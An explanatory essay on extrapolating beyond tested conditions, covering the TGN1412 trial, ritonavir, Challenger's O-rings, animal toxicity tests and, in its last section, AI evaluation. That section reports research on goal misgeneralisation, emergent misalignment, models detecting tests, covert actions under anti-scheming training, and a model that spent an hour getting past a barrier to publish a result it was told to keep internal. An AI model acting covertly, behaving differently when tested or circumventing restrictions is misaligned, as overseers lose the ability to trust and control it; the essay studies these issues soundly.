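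DeLosh and colleagues also showed some students 8 different amounts 25 times each, and others 50 amounts 4 times each. The number of different amounts made no difference to how well the students learned or how they extrapolated. A carpenter who thought like these students would continue her flat line of 20 kilograms down to 5 degrees below zero. Adding tests at 12, 17 and 24 degrees to her notebook would probably not change her mind.

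Some people do seem to rely on memory. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues found that after the same training, some participants extrapolated as if they had learned only the examples, and others as if they had worked out the rule. Roderick Seow repeated the study and reports preliminary evidence that the change to using a rule can be abrupt, as if the rule had suddenly occurred to the person. People who memorise the examples can score as well in training as people who find the rule, so a psychologist may have to test them outside the range they were trained on to tell them apart. The psychologist is in much the same position as Bellot and colleagues' observer.

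*Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue, found that people tended to fall back on their prior beliefs when they had to extrapolate, even after learning the training examples very well. This may be sensible, since examples inside the range give little evidence about what happens outside it. But it means that excellent performance in training is weak evidence that a person will use what she learned once the conditions change.

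### Whether evolution justifies our sense of likeness

Gelman and Markman could count "underwater" as the right answer about the shark because zoologists had already found out how sharks breathe. Their experiment shows how often four-year-olds go by the name. It doesn't show that this is a good policy. We know that it works for sharks from zoology, and zoologists know it by induction from the sharks they have examined. Psychologists can discover which likenesses a mind goes by. To say that it chooses well, they must compare its predictions with the outcomes, and they can do that only for cases that somebody has observed. (Their own conclusions go further than this too, from 46 students in Michigan to people in general.)

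Quine tried to close this gap by appealing to natural selection, which should have eliminated creatures whose sense of likeness misled them. The day-old pups are some evidence that such a sense can be inherited. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, went further and suggested that we should expect evolution to give us generally correct principles of reasoning, so experiments that appear to show people reasoning badly may be misleading.

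Nisbett and colleagues rejected that suggestion, and history supports their view. Natural selection did not prevent educated people, including Renaissance physicians, from believing for generations that the appearance of every medicinal substance shows which disease it cures. These physicians gave patients lungwort for the chest because its spotted leaves look like diseased lungs.

The more basic objection, as Quine admitted, is that biologists rely on induction when they infer the history of life. Granting them that history would not solve the problem. One rat might avoid any taste that has made it ill, while another does the same until midnight tonight and then seeks such tastes out. Both would have survived equally well so far, so natural selection could not yet have favoured the first. We can say that no rat's brain could plausibly work like the second one's, but that judgement also relies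 on induction, from what we have learned about brains.

The defence is still informative for someone who already trusts biology. The theory could have implied that our sense of likeness is hopeless, and it does imply that we should trust it more in some places than in others. Selection favours survival, which doesn't always require being right. Suppose that when a rat falls ill after eating something new, the food is the cause one time in ten. A rat that always avoids the food afterwards is wrong nine times out of ten, but each mistake means missing only a few meals, and avoiding the food the tenth time may save its life. We should therefore expect evolution to have produced some expectations that are usually false.

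The rats' wariness of tastes also fails to protect them in conditions that played no part in selecting it. Rats are hard to kill with a fast poison, because a rat that eats too little to die will avoid the taste from then on. Pest controllers therefore use anticoagulants, which take several days to make a rat ill. By then the rat has usually gone back to the bait many times, and the delay is too long for it to connect the illness with the taste.

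## Records from medicine and engineering of predictions beyond the tested range

A rat that keeps returning to slow-acting bait is relying on a bias that worked under other conditions. Doctors and engineers have made similar errors, and three well-known ones match the carpenter's three new cases. In 2006, investigators used tests in monkeys to choose a dose for people, much as the carpenter might trust a second tube because the first one held. In 1998, a company found that a medicine it had made successfully for two years no longer dissolved properly. In 1986, NASA launched a space shuttle in colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch.

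### A receptor that monkeys and people share

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men at Northwick Park Hospital in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Within 90 minutes all six were ill. Their immune systems had released large amounts of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. Several organs began to fail in at least four of the men. All six survived, some with permanent injuries.

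Each man had received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Monkeys had received 5 to 50 milligrams per kilogram without obvious serious harm, according to the review *TGN1412*. The men's dose was therefore one five-hundredth of the largest dose the monkeys had tolerated.

TeGenero had a good reason for choosing monkeys. The antibody, TGN1412, attaches to the part of a receptor called CD28 that lies outside the cell, and this part is identical in humans, rhesus monkeys and cynomolgus monkeys. CD28 is found on T cells, white blood cells that help to direct immune responses. A T cell normally needs signals through both CD28 and a second receptor to become active, but TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone.

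After the trial some people suspected contamination, but the regulator found that the drug was pure. Others thought that monkey CD28 differed from the human version by up to 4 per cent, so the antibody attached to it less firmly. According to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, later work disproved this too. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008) reported sequencing the receptor in 25 monkeys and finding that its outer part matched the human version in all of them. The antibody also attached to monkey and human T cells about equally well, but it did not produce in monkey T cells the rise in calcium that accompanies activation in human ones.

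In 2010 researchers proposed an explanation that most later reviews accept. After an infection, some T cells stay in the tissues, ready to release inflammatory cytokines if the infection returns. Many of these "effector memory" cells carry the receptor CD28 in people, but in the monkeys they do not, as *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains. The antibody bound CD28 in both species, but in people the receptor was also on the cells that could start the cytokine storm. Comparing the receptors of the two species could not have revealed this difference.

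The explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land?* (2024), a review of antibody design, points out that the other end of the antibody must also engage receptors before the T cell becomes active, and suggests that researchers have underestimated this requirement.

Dividing the monkeys' dose by 500 would have protected the men if people were a hundred times as sensitive as monkeys to the same effect. But if the monkeys lacked the cells that cause the effect, no dose they tolerated would have shown how much a person could tolerate.

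Relying on human cells instead would not necessarily have warned TeGenero. When government scientists added TGN1412 to human blood after the disaster, the cells did not multiply or release a storm of cytokines, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reported. The scientists got both results only when they fixed the antibody to a surface, as *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007) describes. Human blood cells had the disposition to react this way all along, but the triggering condition was missing when the antibody was simply added to blood.

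An official inquiry under Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations about first-in-human drug trials, including a wait between dosing the first volunteer and the next. At Northwick Park, all six men had received the antibody within little more than an hour. Waiting doesn't make the prediction of a drug's effects more accurate, but it can limit the harm to one volunteer if the prediction is wrong.

### One molecule, two crystals

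Ritonavir, a drug against HIV, went on sale in 1996. Its maker, Abbott, had looked for different crystal forms of the drug and found only one. In 1998 some batches of capsules failed a routine test of how well they dissolved. The molecule was the same, but it had crystallised in a new, more stable form, now called form II. Form II dissolved more slowly, so patients would have absorbed too little of the drug, and Abbott had to take the capsules off the market. *Elucidation of crystal form diversity of the HIV protease inhibitor ritonavir* (Morissette, Soukasene and colleagues, 2003) gives a brief account of the case.

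The capsules contained a ritonavir solution too weak for the old form to crystallise, but strong enough for form II to do so once a first crystal was present. Such a solution can last for years if nothing starts that crystal. Chemists at Abbott concluded that a breakdown product of the drug had probably acted as a template for the first crystal.

This is very close to Hume's suggestion that a body's secret nature may change while it looks and feels the same. Maxwell's maxim still holds, because the molecules had a different configuration and the passage of two years was not itself the cause. But nobody could have used the maxim to predict the change without knowing that a second configuration was possible.

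Norton's account of induction fits Abbott's position well. The company's chemists knew that many drugs are exceptions to the rule that each substance has one crystal form, so they had a reason to search for others. Their failure to find a second form was weak evidence that none existed, because a form that needs a rare accident to start crystallising may not appear in a few hundred attempts. Morissette and colleagues later used automated equipment to crystallise ritonavir under many conditions and found both known forms and three more.

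Abbott did not foresee form II, but its dissolution test detected it. The test measured a property of each batch that patients depended on, so it would have caught a change in that property from any cause. Engineers cannot test a single-use rocket this way before it flies.

### Challenger and the flights without damage

The space shuttle Challenger took off from Florida on 28 January 1986, when the temperature was about 31°F, just below freezing. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C).

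Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the boosters' joints. When a booster ignites, the gap at each joint widens slightly, and the ring has to spring outwards at once to keep it closed. On the evening before the launch, staff of NASA and of Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, discussed the forecast in a three-hour teleconference, according to a teaching sheet from the University of Waterloo. Thiokol's engineers first advised against launching below 53 degrees, the limit of their experience. NASA objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

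Some of the discussion concerned earlier flights on which hot gas had damaged O-rings. There had been 24 flights, and engineers had recovered the boosters from 23 of them. Seven of these had some damage to the six main rings in the joints concerned. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, reproduces a list of the seven that two Thiokol employees later gave as an example of the reasoning that night:

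| Launch temperature | Damaged rings, out of six |
|---|---|
| **53°F** | 2 |
| **57°F** | 1 |
| **58°F** | 1 |
| **63°F** | 1 |
| **70°F** | 1 |
| **70°F** | 1 |
| **75°F** | 2 |

The two worst flights are at opposite ends of the list, so temperature seems to make no difference. But the list leaves out the 16 flights without damage, all of which took off at 66°F or above. Here are all 23:

| Launch temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged rings |
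|---|---|---|---|
| **53 to 63°F** | 4 | 4 | 5 of 24 |
| **66 to 70°F** | 10 | 2 | 2 of 60 |
| **72 to 81°F** | 9 | 1 | 2 of 54 |

The four coldest flights all had damage, as did three of the other 19. If temperature had no effect on damage, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis that used only what was known on the night before the launch. They fitted a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped curve for probabilities. Simonoff's version of the fit is

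> log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

where p is the probability that any one main ring suffers damage, T is the launch temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and the logarithm is natural. Each extra degree reduces the odds of damage by about 11 per cent. The formula gives a probability of 5 per cent at 70 degrees, 26 per cent at 53 and 82 per cent at 31. At 31 degrees, then, one would expect about five of the six rings to suffer damage.

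A damaged ring would not necessarily cause a disaster. Each joint had a second ring behind the first, and an official chart published by NASA shows that the first ring had sealed every one of these joints examined, even those with erosion. Dalal and his colleagues therefore also estimated how likely damage was to lead to a complete leak. They put the probability of catastrophe at 13 per cent or more at 31 degrees, and at about 2 per cent if NASA had waited until it was 60 degrees.

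### How much depends on the curve

These figures rely on the curve keeping its shape for 22 degrees below the coldest flight, when the flights themselves spanned only 28 degrees. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the extrapolation "enormous".

The flight at 75 degrees, which had two damaged rings, doesn't fit the trend. Its damage was also of a different kind, because hot gas had blown past the rings without eroding them. Leaving out this flight raises the estimate for 31 degrees from 82 to 96 per cent.

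The choice of formula can matter more. Statisticians often use one of two other S-shaped curves instead of the logistic curve, and all three are almost indistinguishable between 53 and 81 degrees. At 31 degrees, after allowing for sampling error, their average estimates of the risk range from 85 to 97 per cent. Adding a term for the square of the temperature to the logistic formula still gives a good fit in the tested range, but it lowers the average estimate at 31 degrees to 54 per cent. This version is compatible with almost any risk at that temperature, from 0 to 100 per cent, so even the 54 per cent figure is misleadingly precise.

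A much cruder rule also fits. Under this rule, each ring has a constant risk of damage below 65 degrees and a lower constant risk above. From the table, these risks are 5 in 24 and 4 in 114.

| Rule | Risk to each ring at 53°F | Risk to each ring at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| **Logistic curve, all 23 flights** | 26% | 82% |
| **Logistic curve, without the unusual flight at 75°F** | 33% | 96% |
| **One risk below 65°F, another above** | 21% | 21% |

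The crude rule fits the 23 flights slightly better than the logistic curve does, by the usual statistical measure of how probable each makes the results. This comparison unfairly favours the crude rule, because its 65-degree boundary is chosen after seeing the data. So we cannot tell from the flights whether the risk at 31 degrees was nearer to 21 per cent or 82 per cent.

Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, accepts that uncertainty about the right model outside the range of the data "cannot be data driven". He proposes that decision makers choose curves to suit how pessimistic or optimistic they are. But knowledge of rubber can settle some of what the data cannot. Rubber stiffens as it cools, so we can assume that a colder launch is never safer. The curves that best fit the flight data under that assumption put the risk at 53 degrees at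 two rings in six, or a third. The risk at 31 degrees must then be at least that high, and the flight data set no upper limit on it.

Nobody needed to know the exact risk to decide whether to launch. Even if each ring had only the 21 per cent chance of damage given by the crude rule, there was a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the six would be damaged, compared with 19 per cent on a launch above 65 degrees. The case for launching depended on cold having no effect, and the flights were good evidence that it did have one.

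Engineers could also test the rubber without launching a shuttle. At a televised hearing after the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring in a clamp, put it into iced water and showed that it did not spring back at once when he released it. The water was within a degree or so of the launch temperature. Thiokol's engineers had found in laboratory tests the year before the accident that cold rings recovered slowly, which was partly why they worried about the cold. Norton recommends this kind of evidence, a fact about the material that covers the new condition.

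### How often animals and people match

TGN1412, ritonavir and Challenger are famous because something went wrong, so judging prediction by such cases alone would repeat the mistake of listing only the flights with damage. Animal tests of medicines offer a better record, because companies have run thousands of them and then given many of the same drugs to people.

*Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000) uses pooled records from twelve drug companies on 150 drugs that had caused significant harm in human trials. The drugs caused 221 harms, counting each kind of harm once per drug. In 71 per cent of these cases, at least one animal species had shown harm to the same organ. Rodents, mostly rats, had shown it in 43 per cent of cases and other species, mostly dogs, in 63 per cent. When harm did appear in animal tests, it appeared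 within a month in 94 per cent of cases.

The rate varied greatly by organ. Animal tests had predicted 91 per cent of harms to the blood and 85 per cent of harms to the gut, but only 17 of 31 harms to the liver and 5 of 14 to the skin. Some harms were missed because animals cannot report symptoms such as headaches. Olson and colleagues found that neither low doses nor differences in how animals and people break drugs down explained most of the misses. In about nine out of ten, the animals had received the highest doses they could tolerate. Where there were data on the breakdown of the drug, it was usually similar in animals and people.

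The figure of 71 per cent may be too high, because company staff decided what counted as a match and their standard was loose enough that diarrhoea in an animal could match nausea in a person. The figure measures how often animals had given some warning when a drug harmed people, which is different from how likely a volunteer in a first trial is to come to harm if the animals were fine. To work that out, we also need to know how often animals react badly to drugs that are harmless to people, and Olson and colleagues did not collect such cases.

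Suppose 100 of 1,000 new drugs would harm the human liver, and animal tests give warning of 70 of them. The other 900 would not. Two possible rates of false alarm lead to very different conclusions:

| False alarms among the 900 harmless drugs | Drugs with no warning | Of those, drugs that harm people |
|---|---|---|
| **90 (10%)** | 840 | 30, or 3.6% |
| **630 (70%)** | 300 | 30, or 10% |

In the first case, an animal test that finds no harm lowers the risk from 10 per cent to under 4. In the second case, the same result leaves the risk at 10 per cent, so the test is useless even though animals still "predict" 70 per cent of human harms.

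In 2017, Thomas Monticello and colleagues compared results in animals and people for 182 drugs that companies had taken into first human trials. When animals had shown no harm to an organ, people showed none either in 86 per cent of comparisons, and when animals had shown harm, people did too in 43 per cent. People came to such harm in about a fifth of all the comparisons, so an animal test that found no harm reduced the risk only from roughly 20 per cent to 14.

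Bailey, Thew and Balls studied a larger set of drugs and judged dog tests more harshly in *An Analysis of the Use of Dogs in Predicting Human Toxicology*. They conclude that harm in dogs can be considerable evidence of a risk to people, though its strength varies greatly, while the absence of harm is virtually no evidence of safety. Two of the three worked for a group that campaigns against animal experiments, which is a reason to check their methods. But their main conclusion is not far from what the industry's own figures imply.

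These comparisons leave out drugs that companies abandoned because of animal tests. Nobody took those drugs, so we don't know whether they would have harmed people, and the tests may have prevented many disasters that the comparisons don't count. More data of the same kind will not fill this gap. *A big data approach to the concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals* (2018) covers 3,290 approved drugs and formulations, over twenty times as many drugs as Olson and colleagues had, but it still leaves out the abandoned ones.

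The choice of cases can also lower the rate at which animal tests appear to predict harm in people. Olson and colleagues mention two earlier reviews of harms that had led companies to withdraw drugs already on sale. In one, animal tests could have predicted 4 of 24 harms, and in the other they matched 6 of 114. Harms discovered after a drug goes on sale are mostly rare reactions that earlier tests in both animals and people missed.

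Predictions from one species to another can fail even when neither species is human. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, found that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species does so in another about 75 per cent of the time. Rats and mice are fairly close relatives, and the laboratories tested them under similar conditions. To predict cancer in people, toxicologists must also extrapolate from nearly poisonous doses to the small amounts that people encounter.

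### The extrapolator's circle

A company can use a rate of 71 or 86 per cent to estimate how often exceptions occur, but not to determine whether its new antibody is one. To determine that, it has to know whether monkeys resemble people in the respects that matter to this antibody.

Testing a chemical on rats supports a conclusion about people only if no difference between the two species would change the result. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, argued that this requirement undermines much of what researchers claim for animal experiments. Rats and people have evolved different ways of digesting, storing and getting rid of chemicals, so such differences are likely. To find out whether there is one in a particular case, it seems we would have to test the chemical on people, which would make the rat experiment unnecessary. LaFollette and Shanks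 allowed that animal experiments can suggest hypotheses about people, but denied that they can do much to establish them.

The philosopher Daniel Steel called this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know that a model resembles its target in the relevant respects, we seem to need the same knowledge of the target that we wanted the model to supply. Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula does not remove the difficulty, because an investigator must specify which causes may work differently in the new population before using the formula.

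Reiss (2017) explains that a difference between two systems matters only if it concerns a feature on which the causal relation depends. Rats have tails and people don't, but this is irrelevant to whether a chemical is poisonous, whereas a difference in digestion may be decisive. In his example from economics, increasing the amount of money tends to raise prices only under certain arrangements for banking and setting prices, so an economist who applies the finding to another country has to check whether those arrangements exist there.

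*Models and mechanisms* states two conditions that any solution to the circle must meet. The solution must explain how a model can support a conclusion despite some relevant differences, and how someone who knows only a little about the target can judge the model. Steel's solution is to compare the mechanisms in animals and people only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Investigators first work out the steps by which the cause produces the effect in the animal, then use what they know about the species to pick out which steps to compare.

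Investigators comparing two species can shorten the work further by looking at late steps. An earlier difference can affect the outcome only by changing a later step, unless it acts by a separate route. If a late step is the same in both species, investigators don't need to compare many of the steps before it.

Steel's main example, which Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, summarises for general readers, is aflatoxin, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in adult mice, so a toxicologist with only those results could not say which animal to trust. The mechanism helps her decide:

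1. Enzymes in the liver convert aflatoxin into a highly reactive substance. This happens in rats, mice and people.
2. Another enzyme can make that substance harmless. The version in mice does so very efficiently, while rats and people are much worse at it.
3. Whatever remains of the substance attaches to DNA in liver cells and can cause mutations that lead to cancer.

The species differ at the second step, where people are more like rats. Toxicologists could discover this from samples of human liver, and look for the damaged DNA in people who had eaten mouldy food, without giving anyone aflatoxin to see who developed cancer. The reasoning is therefore not fully circular, because they needed to know less about people beforehand than they learned from the comparison.

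A toxicologist who has found aflatoxin attached to human DNA still relies partly on rats for evidence that such damage goes on to cause tumours, because her finding shows only that the first steps occur in people. She has to assume that the last step works in a similar way in people. For aflatoxin, this assumption has independent support, since liver cancer is unusually common where people eat a lot of it.

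The comparison supports her claim that aflatoxin can cause liver cancer in people, but she can't use it to estimate how many will get it. The size of an effect often remains uncertain even when the mechanism is known, as the simulations of terfenadine and ketoconazole showed. The contrast with mice is also less sharp than it looks, because aflatoxin has caused liver tumours in newborn mice in experiments.

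The circle is harder to escape in other fields. An economist who wants to know whether a job-training scheme will work in a new city can seldom examine the mechanism directly, as a toxicologist can by taking a sample of liver. To check that each step works the same way there, she may need so much data from the new city that she could estimate the scheme's effect from those data alone.

A deeper difficulty is knowing where differences are likely. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, which uses the development of statins as its case study, argues that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are alike. In the 1970s the Japanese biochemist Akira Endo found that the first statin did not lower blood cholesterol in rats, an ordinary choice of test animal. He then tried it in hens, where it worked, and it later worked in dogs, monkeys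 and people. The drug blocked the same enzyme in rats, but their livers responded by making much more of the enzyme, a difference that comparing only the enzyme and the drug would not have revealed.

TeGenero made the kind of comparison Steel recommends. The receptor was a sensible place to look for a difference between monkeys and people, since many antibodies fail to recognise an animal's version of their target. Steel could answer that attachment to the receptor is an early step and that he advises comparing later ones. That advice could have helped or misled, depending on the test. Comparing calcium in human and monkey T cells would have shown that the antibody activated the human cells but not the monkey cells. Testing ordinary blood samples for cytokines after adding the antibody would probably have found nothing in either species, and would have made the trial look safer.

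## Tests and observation of AI systems in unfamiliar conditions

TeGenero's staff knew a good deal about T cells before they chose their monkeys, but engineers who train an AI system usually know much less about how it will work. They choose a task and a way of scoring attempts at it, rather than writing rules for the system's behaviour. A program then adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the system until the scores are high. Many different rules could have earned the same scores, so the engineers cannot tell from the scores which rule the system now follows.

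### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to play it, rewarding the agent only when it reached the coin. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

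"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Once the agent played well, the experimenters put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The experimenters called this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system keeps its skills in new conditions but applies them to something other than the task it was trained for.

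The goals "reach the coin", "keep moving right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same behaviour on every training level. To separate the last two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached such a wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the system that estimates how well the game is going gave its highest ratings to positions just before the wall. So two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin, and no training level could have revealed the difference.

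Counting coins would have been a poor way to discover this. The study *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way still got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent therefore seems to have picked up most of its coins because they lay in its path, and its small advantage may only reflect its skill at staying alive.

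In another game, the agent learned to go to a yellow line in a maze. When the experimenters then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape, so the experimenters had to run the test to find out which one the agent would follow. Goodman's onlooker, pilot and passenger, by contrast, each had a reason for comparing bags in a particular way.

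Langosco and colleagues reduced the coin problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, after which the agent went to moved coins much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and extrapolated successfully, going to coins anywhere in the level. But the rule "go to the coin if it is in the last fifth, and otherwise go to the end" fits the same training equally well, so again only a test could show which rule the agent had learned.

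### Narrow training and unrelated questions

The agent in CoinRun had one task, but a language model, which produces text in reply to text, may have to answer almost any question. Companies often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task could change its answers on unrelated subjects.

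Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes without warning the user. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions the experimenters had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

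Any fine-tuning may make a model's answers somewhat worse, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained two copies of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model scored the results. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A copy trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy of the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

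The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Of twelve openly available models, only two showed it in both of two training runs, and three more showed it in one run but not the other. The two that showed it consistently were among the largest, with over 200 billion parameters each. Someone who had generalised from GPT-4o to language models in general would have been wrong about most of the twelve.

The amount of training also mattered. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before its other answers changed. In five of the seven runs where the effect appeared, an earlier copy had at least 90 per cent of the coding skill and no detectable worsening elsewhere. An engineer who tested that copy could not rely on the result after training the model for another half hour.

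Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen sets of bad examples. For twelve of the sets they also trained a control on the same questions with good answers. They scored the models on 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning. Since some kinds of bad behaviour were common even before fine-tuning, they measured each change as a share of the room left for it to grow:

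> shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table gives results for five of the eight models, averaged over the thirteen sets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| **Ministral-3-14B** | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 0.306 | 0.446 |
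| **Qwen3-32B** | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The controls hardly changed, so the bad answers in the training data must have caused most of the shift. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between the shift and model size. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's findings, because the largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, well short of the size at which the effect of insecure code became consistent. But it suggests that some kinds of bad example can affect smaller models too.

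The results at both ends of this table should be treated with caution. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may come from incompetence. The fine-tuning method could adjust one important component in only 16 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers. If that is why the model barely changed, the result is weak evidence of what another method would do to it. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each set, although Schreiber and Goldstein's results had sometimes differed between runs.

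Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of this sort read too much into models' behaviour, because their concepts are vague, their test questions are fragile and they include too few experiments on causes. This criticism is fair for words like "deception", but it applies less to a comparison between two copies of a model that differ only in the examples used to train them.

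### Questions about the sea

Engineers can try to prevent emergent misalignment, for instance by mixing good examples with the bad ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such measures in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing something poisonous, while the rest were harmless. They then asked the model some of Betley's original questions, along with versions that mentioned the sea or fish.

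| Question | Bad answers, ordinary version | Bad answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| **How to make money quickly** | 0% | 4.3% |
| **What to do when bored on a trip** | 0% | 8.7% |
| **Which historical figures to invite to dinner** | 0% | 1.4% |

When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave bad answers to the ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 22.3 per cent when the instructions also asked for each answer in the form of Python code. Training a model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations did not remove the effect either.

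The good examples had narrowed the conditions that triggered bad answers, but had not removed the disposition to give them. A tester who used only the ordinary questions would have recorded a well-behaved model. The triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found all resembled the bad training data, so anyone who knows what is in that data has some idea of which triggers to test. This is much harder with a large commercial model, because its makers have trained it on more text than anyone could read.

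### Being tested as a condition

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could detect an official emissions test, partly by checking whether the steering wheel was turning. The exhaust controls worked fully during a test, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test a thousand times would still have produced good results, because every run included a condition that was missing on the road.

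Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose. A language model may come to behave similarly without anyone intending it, because it has learned from a great deal of text about AI and how people test it. If a model recognises every test as a test, the results show only how it performs a task when it recognises that it is being tested. Its behaviour on the same task in real use, without the signs of a test, remains untested, just as the glue had not been tested in heat and damp together.

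The fact that a model is being tested matters only if the model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently as a result.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, including ordinary chats and long programming sessions. Twelve models read the records and answered questions about where each had come from. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

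Some of this success may not come from recognising tests. Every model that judged the records tended to rate those written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by others, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. They also treat their figures as an upper limit because they asked the models directly, and a model that can identify a test when asked may never do so unprompted.

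Testing whether models act on what they notice requires a different experiment. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported one in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as hiding from the user that they had broken a rule. In one model, o3, the rate of covert action across a wide range of tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

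The researchers could not rule out that the fall in covert action to 0.4 per cent came partly from the models recognising that they were being tested. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and after the training this reasoning mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. The researchers altered the reasoning and found that this recognition had some effect on behaviour. The models acted covertly less often when the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it did not. The 0.4 per cent rate is therefore a good estimate for further tests of the same kind, but it is probably too low for real use.

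Testers also cannot rely on counting how often a model remarks on being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models and found internal signs in all of them that distinguished tests from ordinary chats, but the models gave no hint of this in at least 93.9 per cent of their answers to test questions. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge how well aligned a leading model was, because the model so often said it was being tested.

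Making tests more realistic can remove clues that a model is being tested, such as tidy wording or an empty file system. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why some clues may remain. The gravest risks arise in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to AI systems. A model with this information could reasonably treat the task alone as evidence of a test, however convincing the details. If companies later use models for such tasks, the task will no longer be good evidence of a test, and the earlier results will have come from a condition that no longer holds.

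### What observation in use adds

Watching a system at work shows how it behaves on real tasks, including in conditions that testers did not think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work without supervision for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff saw behaviour that the existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

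Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction. The new model often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it took about an hour to get past a barrier and publish a result that it had been told to share only within the company. In another, a series of steps that each looked acceptable led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

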